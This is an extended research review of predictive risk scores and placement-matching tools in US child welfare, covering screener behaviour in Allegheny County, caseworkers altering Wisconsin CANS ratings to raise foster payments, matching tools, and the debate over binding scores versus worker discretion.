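Research on automation describes two ways people misuse a computer's advice: automation bias, which is following it despite evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, which is ignoring it after seeing it make mistakes, even when it would help. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that Allegheny's screeners showed neither, because they changed their decisions after the tool arrived but didn't follow it blindly.

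The first half of that conclusion is less certain than the second. A screener who never looked at the score and judged only from the call and the records would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. Among referrals that should have carried the flag, staff screened in about the same share whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the faulty scores did little to change these decisions, but also that the flag itself had little effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the tool with raising the screen-in rate for such referrals from 58% to 71%, because no policy seemed to have changed at the time. But the county's evaluators, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, reported several rule changes in the same month, which may account for some of the rise.

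It is hard to be sure because the fault did not affect families at random. A family with a long record had more entries that could wrongly turn into zeros, so the families whose scores were too low may have been the more worrying ones, and staff might have investigated even more of them with the flag in place. A "correct" score is also just the score the model was built to give, so agreement with it does not prove that a child was in danger.

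### New screeners and experienced ones

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that screeners coped with the fault partly because they had learned the job before the score existed. If so, people hired later should have been worse at spotting errors. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and 300 after, with 16 junior screeners who had started later. Another 49 people had worked mostly as temporary staff.

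Experience made no detectable difference to how well screeners caught incorrect scores. When the screen displayed no flag, senior screeners were 14 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral whose score was too low than one correctly given the same score. For junior screeners, the difference was 15 points.

Both groups were much worse at noticing scores that were too high. Across all referrals, an underestimate raised the chance of an investigation by 12 percentage points, while an overestimate lowered it by only about 4. Screeners may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. They may also find it easier to notice an alarming record that the score left out than to work out why a score is too high.

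Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' did. After adjusting for the allegations and other details of the referral, each extra point on the scale raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 with a junior one, or by 8 and 11 percentage points between a score of 5 and a score of 15. The difference is statistically significant but small. Senior screeners investigated a larger share of families at every score, about 6 percentage points more at a score of 13.

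Junior screeners may have relied on the tool more because they had never worked without it, or because they lacked the confidence to disagree with it. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff. Cheng and Chouldechova note that they measured how closely decisions matched the score, not how good the decisions were. If the tool's critics are right, the senior screeners' independence protected families, but it also came with more investigations.

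While the fault lasted, screeners investigated referrals involving Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than referrals involving white children with the same displayed score. Scores for white children were more often too high, and the gap almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for these errors. Yet after the county repaired the fault, the gap at the same score was 5.5 percentage points, and it disappeared only when the researchers adjusted for the allegations and other details. That adjustment would also hide any bias in what callers choose to report.

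### What screeners knew and the pressure they felt

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed nine of Allegheny County's call screeners and four supervisors, and watched most of them at work. The county had by then used the tool for about five years, but most of the staff still knew very little about how it worked. One screener asked the interviewer which facts the tool used.

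The county gave staff a three-hour training session that covered how the model was built when it introduced the tool. The people Kawakami's team met mostly remembered learning how to run the software and read the score, and at least four of the nine screeners had started after the tool arrived. The county published detailed documentation for outsiders but deliberately told staff little, because the designers feared that workers who knew the inputs would enter data to get the score they wanted.

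Instead, screeners bet with each other on what a score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They learned this way that earlier referrals and additional adults tended to raise the score. But they also wrongly thought that more children raised it, when the model gives the number of children a negative weight, and some thought that it still used public benefits records, which the county had dropped in 2018. One screener compared using the tool to having "religious faith", and a supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

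The practice of guessing and comparing may have helped new staff, since screeners work within earshot of each other and discuss scores that puzzle them. A junior screener who doubted a score could ask a colleague who had worked without scores. Cheng and Chouldechova's result may therefore not hold in an office where everyone learned the job with the tool.

Screeners used their knowledge of a family much as the Douglas County teams did. In one case, they attributed a high score to the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the office overrode it. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative who was missing from the tool's data, and the office investigated. Several screeners distrusted high scores in custody disputes, where parents may report each other repeatedly.

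They also thought the tool's purpose differed from theirs. Screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the model predicts removal over two years. A teenager who skips school may have a long history with county agencies and a high score without being in immediate danger. The county might reply that screeners need a tool that predicts longer-term risk precisely because they focus on the present. Both positions are reasonable, but better accuracy won't persuade a worker who rejects the tool's purpose.

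Pressure from managers gave staff another reason to follow the score. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often the office overrode the mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew of an official limit, but several people felt they had gone over an unspoken one in some months. One supervisor said "someone's watching", and some staff admitted they occasionally followed a high score against their own judgement. Caseworkers then complained about being sent to homes for no good reason, and the supervisor could not easily explain the visits because caseworkers do not see the score.

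The designers had staff write down their reasons for overriding the flag to encourage reflection and collect feedback on bad scores, but staff found this tedious. Some said that when the administration replied at all, it explained why the score was right, and one complained that "the input does not feel like a two-way street". Several had stopped giving feedback and believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had.

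Thirteen people in one office are too few to show how common any of this was, and workers may feel pressure without giving in to it. In the earlier data, staff still turned away about a third of the flagged referrals. The interviews do show that agreement with a score is a poor measure of trust in it. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), describes working with Allegheny's staff to design better training, including on when to rely on the tool.

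### Lawyers and judges in hypothetical cases

*Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) tested how a risk score might affect a judge's decision to remove a child, although no child welfare court was known to have used one. About 250 people with experience in child welfare or juvenile law took part. Nearly all were practising lawyers, and only ten were judges and 13 were law students.

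Each participant read about two neglect cases based on real disputes in Texas, one involving ten-year-old Jonas and the other five-year-old Carlos. Answering as the judge, they rated on a six-point scale how likely they were to take the child into state custody, place him in a foster home or leave him with his mother. They then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high risk score and answered the same questions again.

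Participants who saw a high score were about 0.6 points closer to taking Jonas into custody than those who saw a low score, and about 0.8 points closer for Carlos, after adjusting for their first answers. Their first answer was still the best predictor of their second, and their confidence barely changed.

Medium scores also made participants more willing to order custody than low scores did. Trail takes this as a sign that even a moderate score makes lawyers more likely to favour removal. But no participant answered the second set of questions without a score, so it is equally possible that the medium score had no effect and the low score made participants less willing to order custody.

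Every participant read the same hypothetical case, and chance alone determined which score each one saw, so the score must have caused the difference in their answers. It is much harder to infer how large the effect would be in a courtroom, where a family could lose a child and an opposing lawyer could attack the score. The second set of questions also began with the words "Given the new predictive risk modeling score", which was practically an invitation to reconsider. The survey described the model as 90% accurate, a figure that Trail acknowledges no model discussed in the paper reaches. A lawyer who knew that even the highest score in Douglas County meant a 35% chance of removal might have given the score less weight.

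A shift of less than one point on a six-point scale can also leave the decision unchanged. Someone who moves from "definitely not" to the next step up has reacted to the score but still wouldn't remove the child. This may partly explain why the lawyers changed their answers in response to the scores, while Douglas County's teams, who also formed a view before seeing the score, almost never changed a yes-or-no decision.

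### Do workers defer too much or too little?

The Douglas County teams deferred very little to the scores, but that was not necessarily a mistake. Even among children with the highest score, most stayed at home, so a team that followed every high score would have investigated many families whose children were never removed. In the larger Colorado trial, children seem to have come to less harm even though teams did not follow the scores more closely. The better criticism of the Douglas County teams is that they misread the middle of the scale and questioned only the scores they disagreed with.

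Too much deference to the tool is more of a concern in Allegheny, at least among staff who screened in families against their own judgement. Workers who overrode the tool prevented some of its errors, and GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) credits workers with reducing racial disparities too.

Training is unlikely to explain the contrast, since staff in both counties received about three hours of it and were still unsure what the score meant. A more plausible explanation is that Allegheny had a default and managers who tracked overrides, while Douglas County told its teams that the score did not require them to do anything. The before-and-after studies are consistent with this, since the largest changes in Allegheny occurred where the default applied. But the two counties differ in many other ways, and none of these studies varied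 the default, the training or the supervision on its own.

Supervision can also change how workers use a score. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, held 26 interviews in two county agencies and discussed their findings with 39 people in focus groups. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as a source of accountability, while practitioners complained that it often did not fit the content of the referral or legal requirements. If workers expect to answer for disagreeing with a score, they may follow it to protect themselves. Even in Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to screen out a family "because of the score".

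Better training could help workers read a score of 12 correctly, but it would not remove that worry. Managers also cannot tell from the override rate alone whether staff are using the score well. For example, a supervisor who accepted every mistaken flag during Allegheny's software fault would have had a perfect compliance record.

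## Fieldwork on placement: scores that set a foster child's level of care, and matching tools

When an agency decides where a foster child will live, caseworkers often rate the child, and a formula turns their ratings into a recommendation. A caseworker who disagrees with the recommendation may be able to change it by changing the ratings, without having to override it.

### How an agency finds a home

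Suppose a judge has ordered the hungry seven-year-old into foster care. His caseworker looks first for relatives. Many agencies give relatives priority because children who live with them tend to do better and move less often than children in unrelated foster families, according to Casey Family Programs' *How can we improve placement stability for children in foster care?* (2018). Relatives still have to qualify. In Saxena and Guha's *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a Wisconsin supervisor says the agency loses many good placements because relatives can't afford to move or bring their houses up to the safety code.

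If no relative can take the boy, the agency looks for a foster family with a free bed that will accept a child of his age, ideally near his school. Some children need specially trained foster parents or a place in a residential centre, which are harder to find. Sometimes the agency finds no place at all. In Indiana, 228 children spent more than 23 hours in a child welfare office in 2025, as Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reports, and some children have slept there on cots.

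A shortage of homes limits any tool that recommends a placement. If each open home's suitability for a child is scored from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, a worker who picks a home at random gets 0.5 on average. A perfect tool that finds the best of *n* homes gets *n* / (*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.9 with nine open homes, 0.67 with two and 0.5, no better than chance, with one. The calculation also leaves out other children, although a home that takes one child tonight may have no bed for another who needs it tomorrow.

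### What CANS is for, and what Wisconsin does with it

The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS) is a form on which a worker rates a child's problems and strengths. Wisconsin's version has 104 items in eight groups. On the standard scale, workers rate each need from 0 (no evidence of a problem) to 3 (the child needs immediate or intensive help). They complete the form within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. They mostly rate the child's behavior over the past 30 days.

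The developers meant CANS mainly to help people communicate. As Saxena and Guha describe it, the people planning a child's care were supposed to discuss the child, reach a view and record it on the form, so that the care plan followed from needs everyone could see. An agency could then use the forms to check whether its services were helping. This reasoning is sensible, because a therapist, a foster mother and a caseworker may each know a different part of a child's life, and a common list makes it harder to overlook something.

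Wisconsin also feeds the ratings into an algorithm with three outputs: the mental health services the child should receive, the level of foster home the child needs (1 to 5, with more training required at higher levels) and the amount the state pays the foster parents. The state pays more for children with greater needs because it expects them to take more time and money to look after.

Suppose foster parents get $450 a month, plus $50 for each need rated 2 and $100 for each need rated 3 (the amounts are invented). A boy in their care sleeps badly and has violent tantrums. His caseworker rates both problems 2, so his foster parents get $550. After six months of patient care he is much calmer, and both ratings should now be 1, which would cut the payment to $450. To keep it at $550, the caseworker would have to leave both ratings at 2, even though the boy has largely overcome the problems.

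### The Wisconsin fieldwork

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) examines how workers handled this arrangement at a private agency that serves about 900 families and 1,300 children under contract to the state. Between August 2019 and March 2020, the lead researcher sat in on 55 meetings, 15 to plan new cases and 40 to review children's progress towards a permanent home, and interviewed 20 staff. The 2023 paper by Saxena and Guha extends the fieldwork to two years and 80 meetings. It also reports 20 interviews, apparently with the same people, since their jobs and years of experience match. The second paper therefore adds detail to the first but does not independently confirm it.

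Of the 20 interviewees, 17 knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool", and 18 complained that it left little room for judgement. Eighteen also recognised that caseworkers altered ratings to get foster parents more money. Newer workers learned from experienced colleagues how to do this without attracting attention. Eight interviewees saw nothing unethical or unsound in the resulting decisions because, to them, this was how the system worked.

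Staff said they altered the ratings because the basic payment was too low, good foster homes were scarce, and some foster parents who could no longer afford to keep a child had given notice. Some staff also described foster parents who ran their homes like a business and exaggerated children's behaviour. One supervisor said that a family that had received $1,500 for its last child would expect $1,500 for the next, whatever that child needed.

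As a legitimate alternative, workers could request an "exceptional rate" to cover costs such as transport or activities, but this took extra time and needed a supervisor's approval. One supervisor said that busy workers were unlikely to think of it until they were submitting a form due the next day. Two data specialists said that caseworkers' annual performance reviews were based partly on whether they submitted their forms on time. The extra work and deadline pressure could lead a worker to change a few numbers instead.

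Workers who can set the ratings to reach a chosen payment have a good deal of control, so the complaint about judgement seems odd at first. But they lacked a convenient way to say openly that a child was doing well and that the family still needed the money. Unlike a written override in Allegheny, an altered CANS rating leaves no trace, and anyone reading the file later will take it for an honest description of the child.

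These interviews are good evidence that staff altered ratings and why, but they cannot show how often. The researchers did not compare the forms with independent assessments of the same children. Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, the front-line workers who conduct the assessments, while eight were supervisors and six worked on permanency. The researchers chose experienced staff because such staff knew the system better. They did not interview foster parents, so the claims about greedy families come only from people on the other side of the pay negotiation. The percentages are also rough. In places, the 2021 paper reports 18 of 20 people as 80% rather than 90%.

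### What an altered rating can do to a child

Twelve interviewees recognised that an exaggerated rating can lead to treatment the child doesn't need. A case manager described therapists asking a child why he was so sad when he did not feel sad. Unneeded therapy costs money and takes up appointments, and staff worried that it also teaches children that something is wrong with them.

The ratings can mislead staff even when workers fill in the form honestly. A clinical therapist at the agency explained that children often behave worse for a while after starting therapy, because they have begun to face what happened to them. CANS records the worse behaviour but not the reason for it. The agency also used changes in the ratings to track children's mental health, and those changes could affect where a child lived, so a child might have to move just as the treatment was starting to work.

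Some workers changed ratings because the form had no place for what they knew. One child became severely ill around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide full-time care. The form covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the ratings in advance. Their prediction was probably better than the formula's, but the record now showed symptoms the child did not yet have.

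The effect of false ratings on stability is harder to judge. If an extra $100 a month persuades a good foster family to keep a child, a false rating may spare the child another move, which could matter more than an inaccurate form. But the payment rule works against stability because it cuts a family's income when the child improves. One supervisor said some foster parents who took children to therapy and activities got half as much as others who made no effort. Wisconsin could remove much of the temptation to give false ratings by paying for the work a family does, or by guaranteeing the payment for a year or two regardless of the ratings.

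Shortages give workers another reason to alter the form. CANS may recommend a residential centre for a child with severe needs when the centres are full. Saxena and Guha report that staff then manipulate the scores and place the child in a group home or foster family poorly equipped to cope. Presumably they understate the child's needs. If some ratings are too high because of pay and others too low because of a lack of beds, nobody can correct the records by lowering every rating.

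This also complicates any test of whether the recommendations are good, such as comparing children placed at the recommended level with similar children placed above or below it. Suppose that CANS recommends residential care for ten children, but only six beds are free. If staff lower the other four children's ratings until the formula recommends a foster home, the data will show that all ten placements followed the recommendation. If those four do badly, their outcomes will count against CANS, even though it originally recommended residential care for them. Researchers could avoid this by having someone with no role in pay or placement complete a separate assessment.

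### Three other tools at the same agency

The agency used three more tools, which help to show what staff objected to.

| Tool | What staff rate | What the ratings lead to | Effect on case-by-case judgement, according to 20 interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANS | The child's needs and strengths | Services, level of care and pay | 16 said it hindered |
| Anti Sex-Trafficking Response Tool | Warning signs of trafficking in children over ten | Compulsory referral above a threshold | 15 said it hindered |
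| Legal Permanency Status Tool | The quality of the placement and obstacles to permanency | A record for tracking progress | 12 said it hindered |
| Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei) | The effects of trauma, the child's relationships and the carers' capacity | A plan that the team agrees | 17 said it helped |

Staff using the trafficking tool must refer a child to a specialist team if they tick three "at-risk" signs or a single "high-risk" one. Most interviewees said the tool had made them more alert to trafficking. But a referral could take a child away from a case manager the child trusted. One case manager was working with a teenager who had a long-term boyfriend, and colleagues looking at the checklist wondered whether he was her pimp. The case manager knew the girl well and thought a referral would be a mistake. A supervisor on the specialist team said the team was receiving many unnecessary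 calls.

The permanency tool rates a placement as good, fair or poor, and staff found the definitions vague. A placement could become "good" because the court had set a hearing date, even if the child then waited three years for a permanent home. In 35 of the 40 review meetings researchers observed in the first study, staff filled in the tool near the end as a formality.

Staff liked 7ei, which the agency had developed itself. The team scores a family in seven areas, such as how well the child copes with stress and whether the carers have support, and then discusses what to do. The scores do not trigger a payment or a referral. The agency's leaders chose not to combine them into one number because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate a single score.

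Staff disliked the permanency tool even though it had no automatic consequence, which suggests that removing automatic consequences is not enough to make workers accept a score. 7ei also came with training, specialist advice and long meetings with experienced colleagues, any of which could explain its popularity. Even so, 11 of the 20 interviewees said 7ei needed more training and oversight or added to a heavy workload.

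### Tools that match a child with a family

CANS recommends a kind of home, while a matching tool ranks particular families. In its simplest form, the tool checks whether a family meets each of the child's requirements and gives the family a weighted score:

score = (*w₁m₁* + *w₂m₂* + … + *wₖmₖ*) / (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₖ*)

Here *m* is 1 if the family meets a requirement and 0 if it does not, and *w* is the requirement's importance. Suppose a girl has a brother who should stay with her (weight 5), needs carers with experience of autism (weight 3) and wants to remain at her school (weight 2). A nearby family that would take both children but knows nothing about autism scores 0.7. Another nearby family that knows autism well but has only one bed scores 0.5. If her caseworker raises the weight for autism experience to 8, the first family's score falls to 0.47 and the second's rises to 0.67.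 Nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the weights and finding out what families will really accept.

INFORMS's *The U.S. Foster Care System* reports that caseworkers did not trust the recommendations of a matching tool used by Pennsylvania's statewide adoption exchange and regarded it as ineffective. Agencies also struggled to coordinate the design with an IT contractor and to collect data across 67 counties. In 2016, Slaugh and other operations researchers built a spreadsheet version that let staff change the weights for each child and decide how far away to search. This leaves the important judgement with the worker, who can see why one family ranks above another. That should make the rankings easier to trust, but it doesn't show whether more children found families.

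Family-Match, which recommends adoptive parents, has been tried more widely, with disappointing results. The Associated Press investigated it in 2023, and KTVZ published the main findings in *Does an AI tool help boost adoptions?* Two states dropped the tool after pilots that produced only a few adoptions. Social workers in Florida, Georgia and Virginia said it was not useful and often led them to families unwilling to adopt the child. Florida agencies were more positive and said it gave them access to a broader pool of prospective parents. The tool's founder called it valuable to the people who actively use it.

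A better formula would not necessarily solve the problem of unwilling families. A couple may tick a box saying they would consider a teenager, then decline when a social worker calls about a particular one. If the tool's data include only general answers like this, it will keep recommending that couple.

The small number of adoptions does not show whether Family-Match works. Judges had described some of the children as the "least adoptable" (Taipei Times, 2023). A few adoptions could be a real achievement if hardly any of these children would otherwise have found parents, but the tool achieved nothing if social workers would have found the same parents anyway. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing what happened to similar children whose workers did not use Family-Match, and the reported adoption counts do not include that comparison.

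### Which claims about stability have a comparison group

Placement stability means a child does not keep moving between homes. Saxena and colleagues define it as no more than three moves in 36 months, so a child could move once a year and still count as stable.

The best-supported claim is about living with relatives rather than about algorithms. Casey Family Programs cites a systematic review that compared children living with relatives with children in other foster care, and found that those with relatives were least likely to have unstable placements. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because relatives may be readier to take children who are easier to look after, and those children would probably have moved less wherever they lived.

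Casey reports favourable results for Every Child a Priority (ECAP), a matching tool that combines a child's needs and a family's preferences with information on which homes have space. Casey says that placement stability improved by nearly 25% and that the median time to permanency fell by 53 days. It mentions no comparison group for these figures in its summary, and they could reflect other changes at the agencies. Casey also reports that children placed using ECAP spent 12% less time in foster care and moved less often than "similar children" placed without it.

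Casey's only source for these figures is a video by the company that sells ECAP. The figures depend heavily on how the company chose the similar children. A worker with a week to plan a move can compare several families, while one with a child in the office at midnight will take the first available bed. If agencies used ECAP mainly for planned moves, the children placed with it would have had more stable placements even if the tool had no effect.

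Comparing children placed by a matching tool with other children can also overstate the tool's benefit, because one child's placement can take a good home from another. Suppose two children need homes, and one available family is excellent and the other is poor. If the tool places one child with the excellent family, the comparison child gets the poor one. The first child does better, but the two children together are no better off than if they had swapped. A good matching tool can still help overall, for example by sending a deaf child to a family that knows sign language and another child elsewhere. To measure that gain, researchers have to follow every child who competes for the same homes.

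Staff in Wisconsin also believed that 7ei had improved stability. Saxena and colleagues mention a study by independent researchers that reported better stability and permanency for teams using it. Workers often cited this study when they wanted courts to trust them, but of the people interviewed, only the programme director could find it. The result would apply to the whole programme, which included training, advice and meetings as well as the scoring tool. The two Wisconsin papers describe workers' experience of CANS but do not compare children's placements with and without the tool.

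### Indiana's pilot

Indiana is developing its own algorithm to match children with foster families. The state had nearly 11,500 children living outside their homes in October 2026, slightly fewer than in January 2025, but the number of foster homes had fallen faster. Focal News reported on 1 December that the project, a three-year pilot, began on 30 September with a federal grant of $600,000. Staff and foster parents will be able to see the matches, and staff will be able to override them. Harmony Gist, the child welfare agency's chief of staff, described current placement decisions as unstructured and intuitive. She expects the tool to use AI eventually, although the agency's confidentiality rules restrict this for now.

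The plan differs from earlier announcements. In May, the Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) described a programme for predictive risk models, which would help agencies to divert low-risk families from foster care and respond quickly to high-risk ones. Indiana's agency was one of ten to win a grant. In August, the Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) also referred to predictive risk models and did not mention matching. The plans may have changed, or the state may intend to predict the risk that a placement will break down and rank homes accordingly. That would be a very different use of a score, because it would affect where a child already in care lives rather than whether a child enters care at all.

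According to Focal News, the algorithm will look for patterns in successful past placements. Those patterns can mislead, because agencies don't place children at random. Suppose workers send their most troubled children to an outstanding foster mother and easier children to an average family. Half of the placements with the foster mother last, compared with 80% of those with the family. A naive model will rank the average family first. Avoiding this mistake requires accurate information about how troubled each child was at the start, and ratings altered to raise a payment or to fit an available bed would not provide it. The developers also have to define success carefully. A placement that ends after two months because the child has gone home to his parents is a good result, but a model that only rewards long placements would count it as a failure.

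The shortage of foster homes will limit even a well-designed tool. The Administration for Children and Families (2026) has offered up to $2.5 million for a national centre to help every state reach more than one foster home per child by 2029. Sweetspot's *Foster Parents Network Analytics Hub (HUB)*, a summary of that grant on a site that lists government funding, includes better matching among the centre's tasks. Reaching that ratio would help, but a state could still have too few homes for teenagers or for siblings who need to stay together.

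Indiana's grant also covers evaluating the results. Showing caseworkers matches for a random half of the children, as the Colorado researchers did with risk scores, would be a poor test, because both halves would compete for the same homes. The state could instead introduce the tool in its regions in random order, then compare all foster children in regions that have it with all those in regions still waiting for it. As well as placement moves, the evaluators could count the children who spend the night in an office, which would show whether faster searches lead to more beds or only let caseworkers learn sooner that none are available.

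## Argument and simulation: what happens if worker judgement is removed

Researchers have not yet studied an agency that leaves the decision to investigate entirely to a predictive risk model. Claims about how this would affect families are based on argument, two simulations that used real referrals, and evidence from a few places where a simpler kind of score already has mandatory consequences.

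### Advice, defaults and binding scores

An agency that adopts a score must decide how much discretion to leave its workers. It can offer the score as advice, as both Colorado counties did, and let teams decide otherwise. It can set a default action, as Allegheny County does for its highest-scoring families, and require a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Or it can make the score binding, so that a given result always leads to a given action.

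Staff can often override a default in practice. GroupLens found that between August 2016 and May 2018, supervisors screened out 21% of the children whom the AFST had marked for mandatory investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who counted referrals and used the scores staff actually saw, put the share at about a third. Workers can also feel bound where no default exists. One caseworker believed that staff "absolutely have to" investigate anything labelled high risk, a label that started at a score of 15, although the mandatory flag started at 18.

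Michigan has gone further at a later step. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Child Protection Law* (1975), the state must open a protective services case when an investigation finds evidence of abuse or neglect and the SDM form indicates a high or intensive risk of future harm. If the form indicates a low or moderate risk, the state must instead help the family get services in the community. These rules took effect in July 1999. The Michigan Legislature (2000) identified the form by its number and allowed only revisions that measured risk better. Under the Michigan Legislature's *2010 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2010), a high score also required the state to list the perpetrator, but the current section no longer includes this requirement.

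Caseworkers still supply the answers on the checklist, so a caseworker who thinks the result is wrong may be able to change an answer, much as Wisconsin caseworkers altered CANS ratings. A binding predictive model would be stricter because it would take its data directly from government records. Michigan's rule also covers only one decision. Baron and Doyle's team found a large racial disparity in removals in Michigan, where the law does not make removal depend on the form.

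| Constraint | What a worker who disagrees can do | Where it has operated |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decide otherwise | Both Colorado counties, Northampton County |
| Default | Ask a supervisor to override it | Allegheny County |
| Binding score based on a worker's ratings | Change the ratings, or use any override the form allows | Michigan (opening a case), Wisconsin (foster parents' pay) |
| Binding score based on government records | Nothing | Simulations only |

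### The argument for keeping discretion

The argument against letting a score decide runs roughly as follows.

1. Risk scores leave out facts that matter, including details of the current allegation and the family's present circumstances.
2. Workers can see some of what the scores leave out.
3. Errors in child welfare do grave harm, and agencies often cannot undo them.
4. A rule that applies to everyone repeats its errors in every family of the same kind.
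5. Some person must be able to explain the decision and answer for it.

Agencies should therefore give workers the power to overrule the score.

Eileen Munro gave an influential official statement of this view in her 2011 review of child protection in England for the government. She concluded that years of added procedures, targets and forms had crowded out professional judgement. Social workers had learned to comply with the process and had too little time to get to know children. Munro was criticising paperwork, but a binding score would take the same tendency much further. In the United States, Emily Bosk interviewed caseworkers who use actuarial checklists and examined what they do when their own view of a family differs from the checklist result.

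The scores do omit relevant information. In Colorado, the text of a new referral never reaches the state servers that calculate the score. In Allegheny, the GroupLens researchers watched a caseworker handle a referral with a score of 20 about a child who was already in custody, so a home visit would have achieved little. Another caseworker wanted to override a low-risk default because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine and there had been a similar allegation in an earlier referral.

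Saxena (2023), in *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, adds that a family's risks and strengths change and affect one another, so an estimate made at one moment will mislead. For example, a father's drinking may matter much less once a grandmother moves in. Saxena also points out that models mostly use easily counted facts about individuals and leave out the strain that the child welfare system itself puts on parents.

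A score can also predict risk accurately and still be a poor guide to which children to investigate. Suppose an investigation would lower one child's chance of serious harm from 40% to 38%, and another's from 15% to 5%. A rule that ranks children by risk would prioritize the first child, although the second would benefit five times as much. Grimon and Mills report that in the large Colorado county, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the past year. Another investigation may have done little more for those children.

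Emily Keddell, a social work researcher in New Zealand, has argued that child protection data partly record which families officials watch, so a model can rate families as higher risk because they are watched more closely. In MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, Richard Wexler of the NCCPR was blunter about models repeating bias: "You have not eliminated the bias; you have magnified the bias."

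### The argument for limiting it

The opposing case starts from decades of studies comparing experts with formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the studies then available and found that simple statistical rules nearly always predicted at least as well as trained clinicians. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, and experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%.

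One reason is that experts are inconsistent. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) separates two sources of error. Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter of judgements around that average:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose screeners rate a family's risk one point too high on average, with a standard deviation of three points between screeners. Their mean squared error is 1 + 9 = 10. A formula that is always two points too high has an error of only 4. It is more biased than the screeners and still more accurate. (The example flatters the formula, because a real one errs by different amounts for different families.)

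Discretion also lets prejudice affect decisions. Michigan's workers, who were not using a predictive model, were much more likely to remove Black children than white children at the same risk. Letting people override an algorithm can also increase racial disparities. GroupLens cites Alex Albright's study of Kentucky bail hearings, in which judges' departures from a risk tool's recommendations left racial gaps wider than they would have been under the tool alone, and wider than before the tool existed.

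Defenders of formulas accept that exceptions exist. Meehl, for example, described a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, and said that anyone who learns the man has just broken his leg should ignore it. But people who are allowed to make exceptions tend to make too many. Eiermann and colleagues found that the Douglas County teams looked for reasons to discount scores that surprised them but never questioned the ones they liked.

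The omission of the current allegation may also be temporary. The AFST has included the type of allegation since 2018, and a language model can read the caller's whole account. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (2026) compared ChatGPT with 581 social workers on 12 anonymised referrals. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. ChatGPT did better than the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. Twelve referrals are too few to justify replacing anyone, but it is getting harder to defend worker judgement on the grounds that software cannot read some of the evidence.

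The seriousness of errors does not support either side, because if a binding rule made fewer serious errors than workers do, that would be a reason to adopt it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether workers improve decisions when they depart from the score.

### Repeated errors and scattered ones

A rule that misses fewer endangered children than screeners do on a single report can still miss more of them over several reports, because it repeats its errors. Suppose three callers report the same endangered child over a year, and each time a different screener has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If the screeners err independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. A rule might miss only 20% of such children on the first report, but unless the records change, it will miss the same 20% every time.

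If the child is safe and each of three screeners has a 30% chance of ordering a needless investigation, the chance that the family goes through at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A rule that wrongly flags 20% of safe families would leave the other 80% alone, however often a hostile neighbour called. When screeners are inconsistent, each new call is another chance of an investigation, which may rescue an endangered child but intrudes on a safe family.

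Real agencies fall in between. Screeners read their colleagues' old notes, so their errors are not independent, and the AFST counts earlier referrals, so a new call can raise the score. An error in a formula is also easier to correct everywhere at once, if somebody notices it. Allegheny's software fault lasted more than a year, and during that time screeners who checked the records themselves were the only protection against it.

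### Allegheny without its screeners

In the GroupLens study, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues simulated what the AFST would have done alone. They used 51,750 records from August 2016 to May 2018, each covering one child on one referral that staff were free to screen in or out. Their rule was to screen in every record with a score of 15 or more and no others, which would have led to slightly more investigations than staff ordered. They used corrected scores, so the software fault does not affect the result.

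| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the AFST | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the AFST | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The AFST alone (simulated) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The rule would have added about 2,400 Black children to those whom the county investigated and taken away about 400 white children. Workers disagreed with it at similar rates for both groups, in 35% of cases for Black children and 37% for white children. The difference was in the direction. Workers left alone 22.3% of all Black children against the rule, and investigated 13.1% against the rule. For white children the two figures nearly balance, at 17.6% and 19.5%. (The paper's text gives 29.5% for the last figure, but its totals add up only with 19.5%.)

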